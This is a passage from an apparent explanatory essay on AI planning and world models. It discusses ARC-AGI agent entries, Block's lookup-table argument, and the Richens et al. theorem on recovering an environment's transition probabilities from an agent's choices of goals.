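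The organizers also ran a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short action sequences and saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and some reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games or give it a learned policy for exploring. However, one of the submissions switched to weights from reinforcement learning after six hours.

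This kind of account is much more useful than a score alone because other researchers can see what the system had practiced, what it could remember and which parts of the work happened outside the model. Developers of the large commercial models rarely publish such details.

### Block's lookup table

A test contains a finite number of situations, however much researchers vary it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this fact to argue that behavior alone can't establish intelligence. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation of limited length by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line of that conversation.

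The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers without thinking for itself. The same method works for any planning test. A table could list the right action for every sequence of observations the subject might have made. A subject using the table would pass without predicting anything, because whoever filled it in had already worked out the consequences.

For a short test, such a table can be tiny. The crow study required only two entries in its test phase: platform, take the stone; dispenser, take the hook. For longer tests, it grows very quickly. Suppose a game can respond to each action in 10 ways. The number of possible histories after T responses is:

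10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10ᵀ

Each response multiplies the number of possible histories by 10. There are a trillion after 12 responses, and after 80 there are about as many as the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that a long enough test is therefore good practical evidence against a lookup table, since no physical machine could store one large enough.

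Block's argument is about what is possible in principle, so the size of the table doesn't refute it. But the size matters a lot when judging a real system. A language model that plays long, unpredictable games well can't have stored a separate answer for every history, so it must use something more compact.

A compact method can work without lookahead, as the Blocksworld template does. A longer test of the same kind makes a full table less plausible but doesn't rule out such a template.

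### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities in the model-based rule. The proof shows how to recover this estimate by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

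Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time, and researchers want to work this out from an agent's choices alone. They tell the agent to try the door 10 times and let it choose between two goals: opening the door at most k times, or opening it more than k times. The agent commits to one goal with its first action. When k is 6, a capable agent should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of happening. When k is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 70%. By repeating this for other actions and states, the researchers can build a model of the whole environment.

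The accuracy depends on how long and how well the agent can pursue a goal. Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal, where a step can itself take several actions. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that with δ = 0.1 it achieves every goal with at least 90% of the highest possible probability. The theorem then guarantees that:

error in P ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

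For the door, with P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when n = 101 and about 0.7 points when n = 10,001. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for an agent that considers only its next step, such as the greedy chooser described at the beginning. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

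- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large set, including odd ones such as opening a door at most seven times.

No animal or language model has passed a test that broad. A high average score isn't enough, because an agent could do well on most goals and badly on the ones that would reveal a particular probability. The theorem also applies to the taxi models. Because their implied map of New York was badly wrong, they could not have been reliable at reaching every possible goal in the city, however well they did on ordinary trips.

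Even an agent that met all the conditions might not plan. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. A huge version of Block's table could list the best action for every goal and history. Researchers could query the table about doors, note where its answers switched, and recover accurate transition probabilities. They could then use those probabilities to plan, even though each of the table's answers came from a lookup.

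An agent can also have an explicit model and make little use of it, just as the Sokoban network made little use of its information about the next box. A person may know that a road is closed and still turn onto it out of habit.
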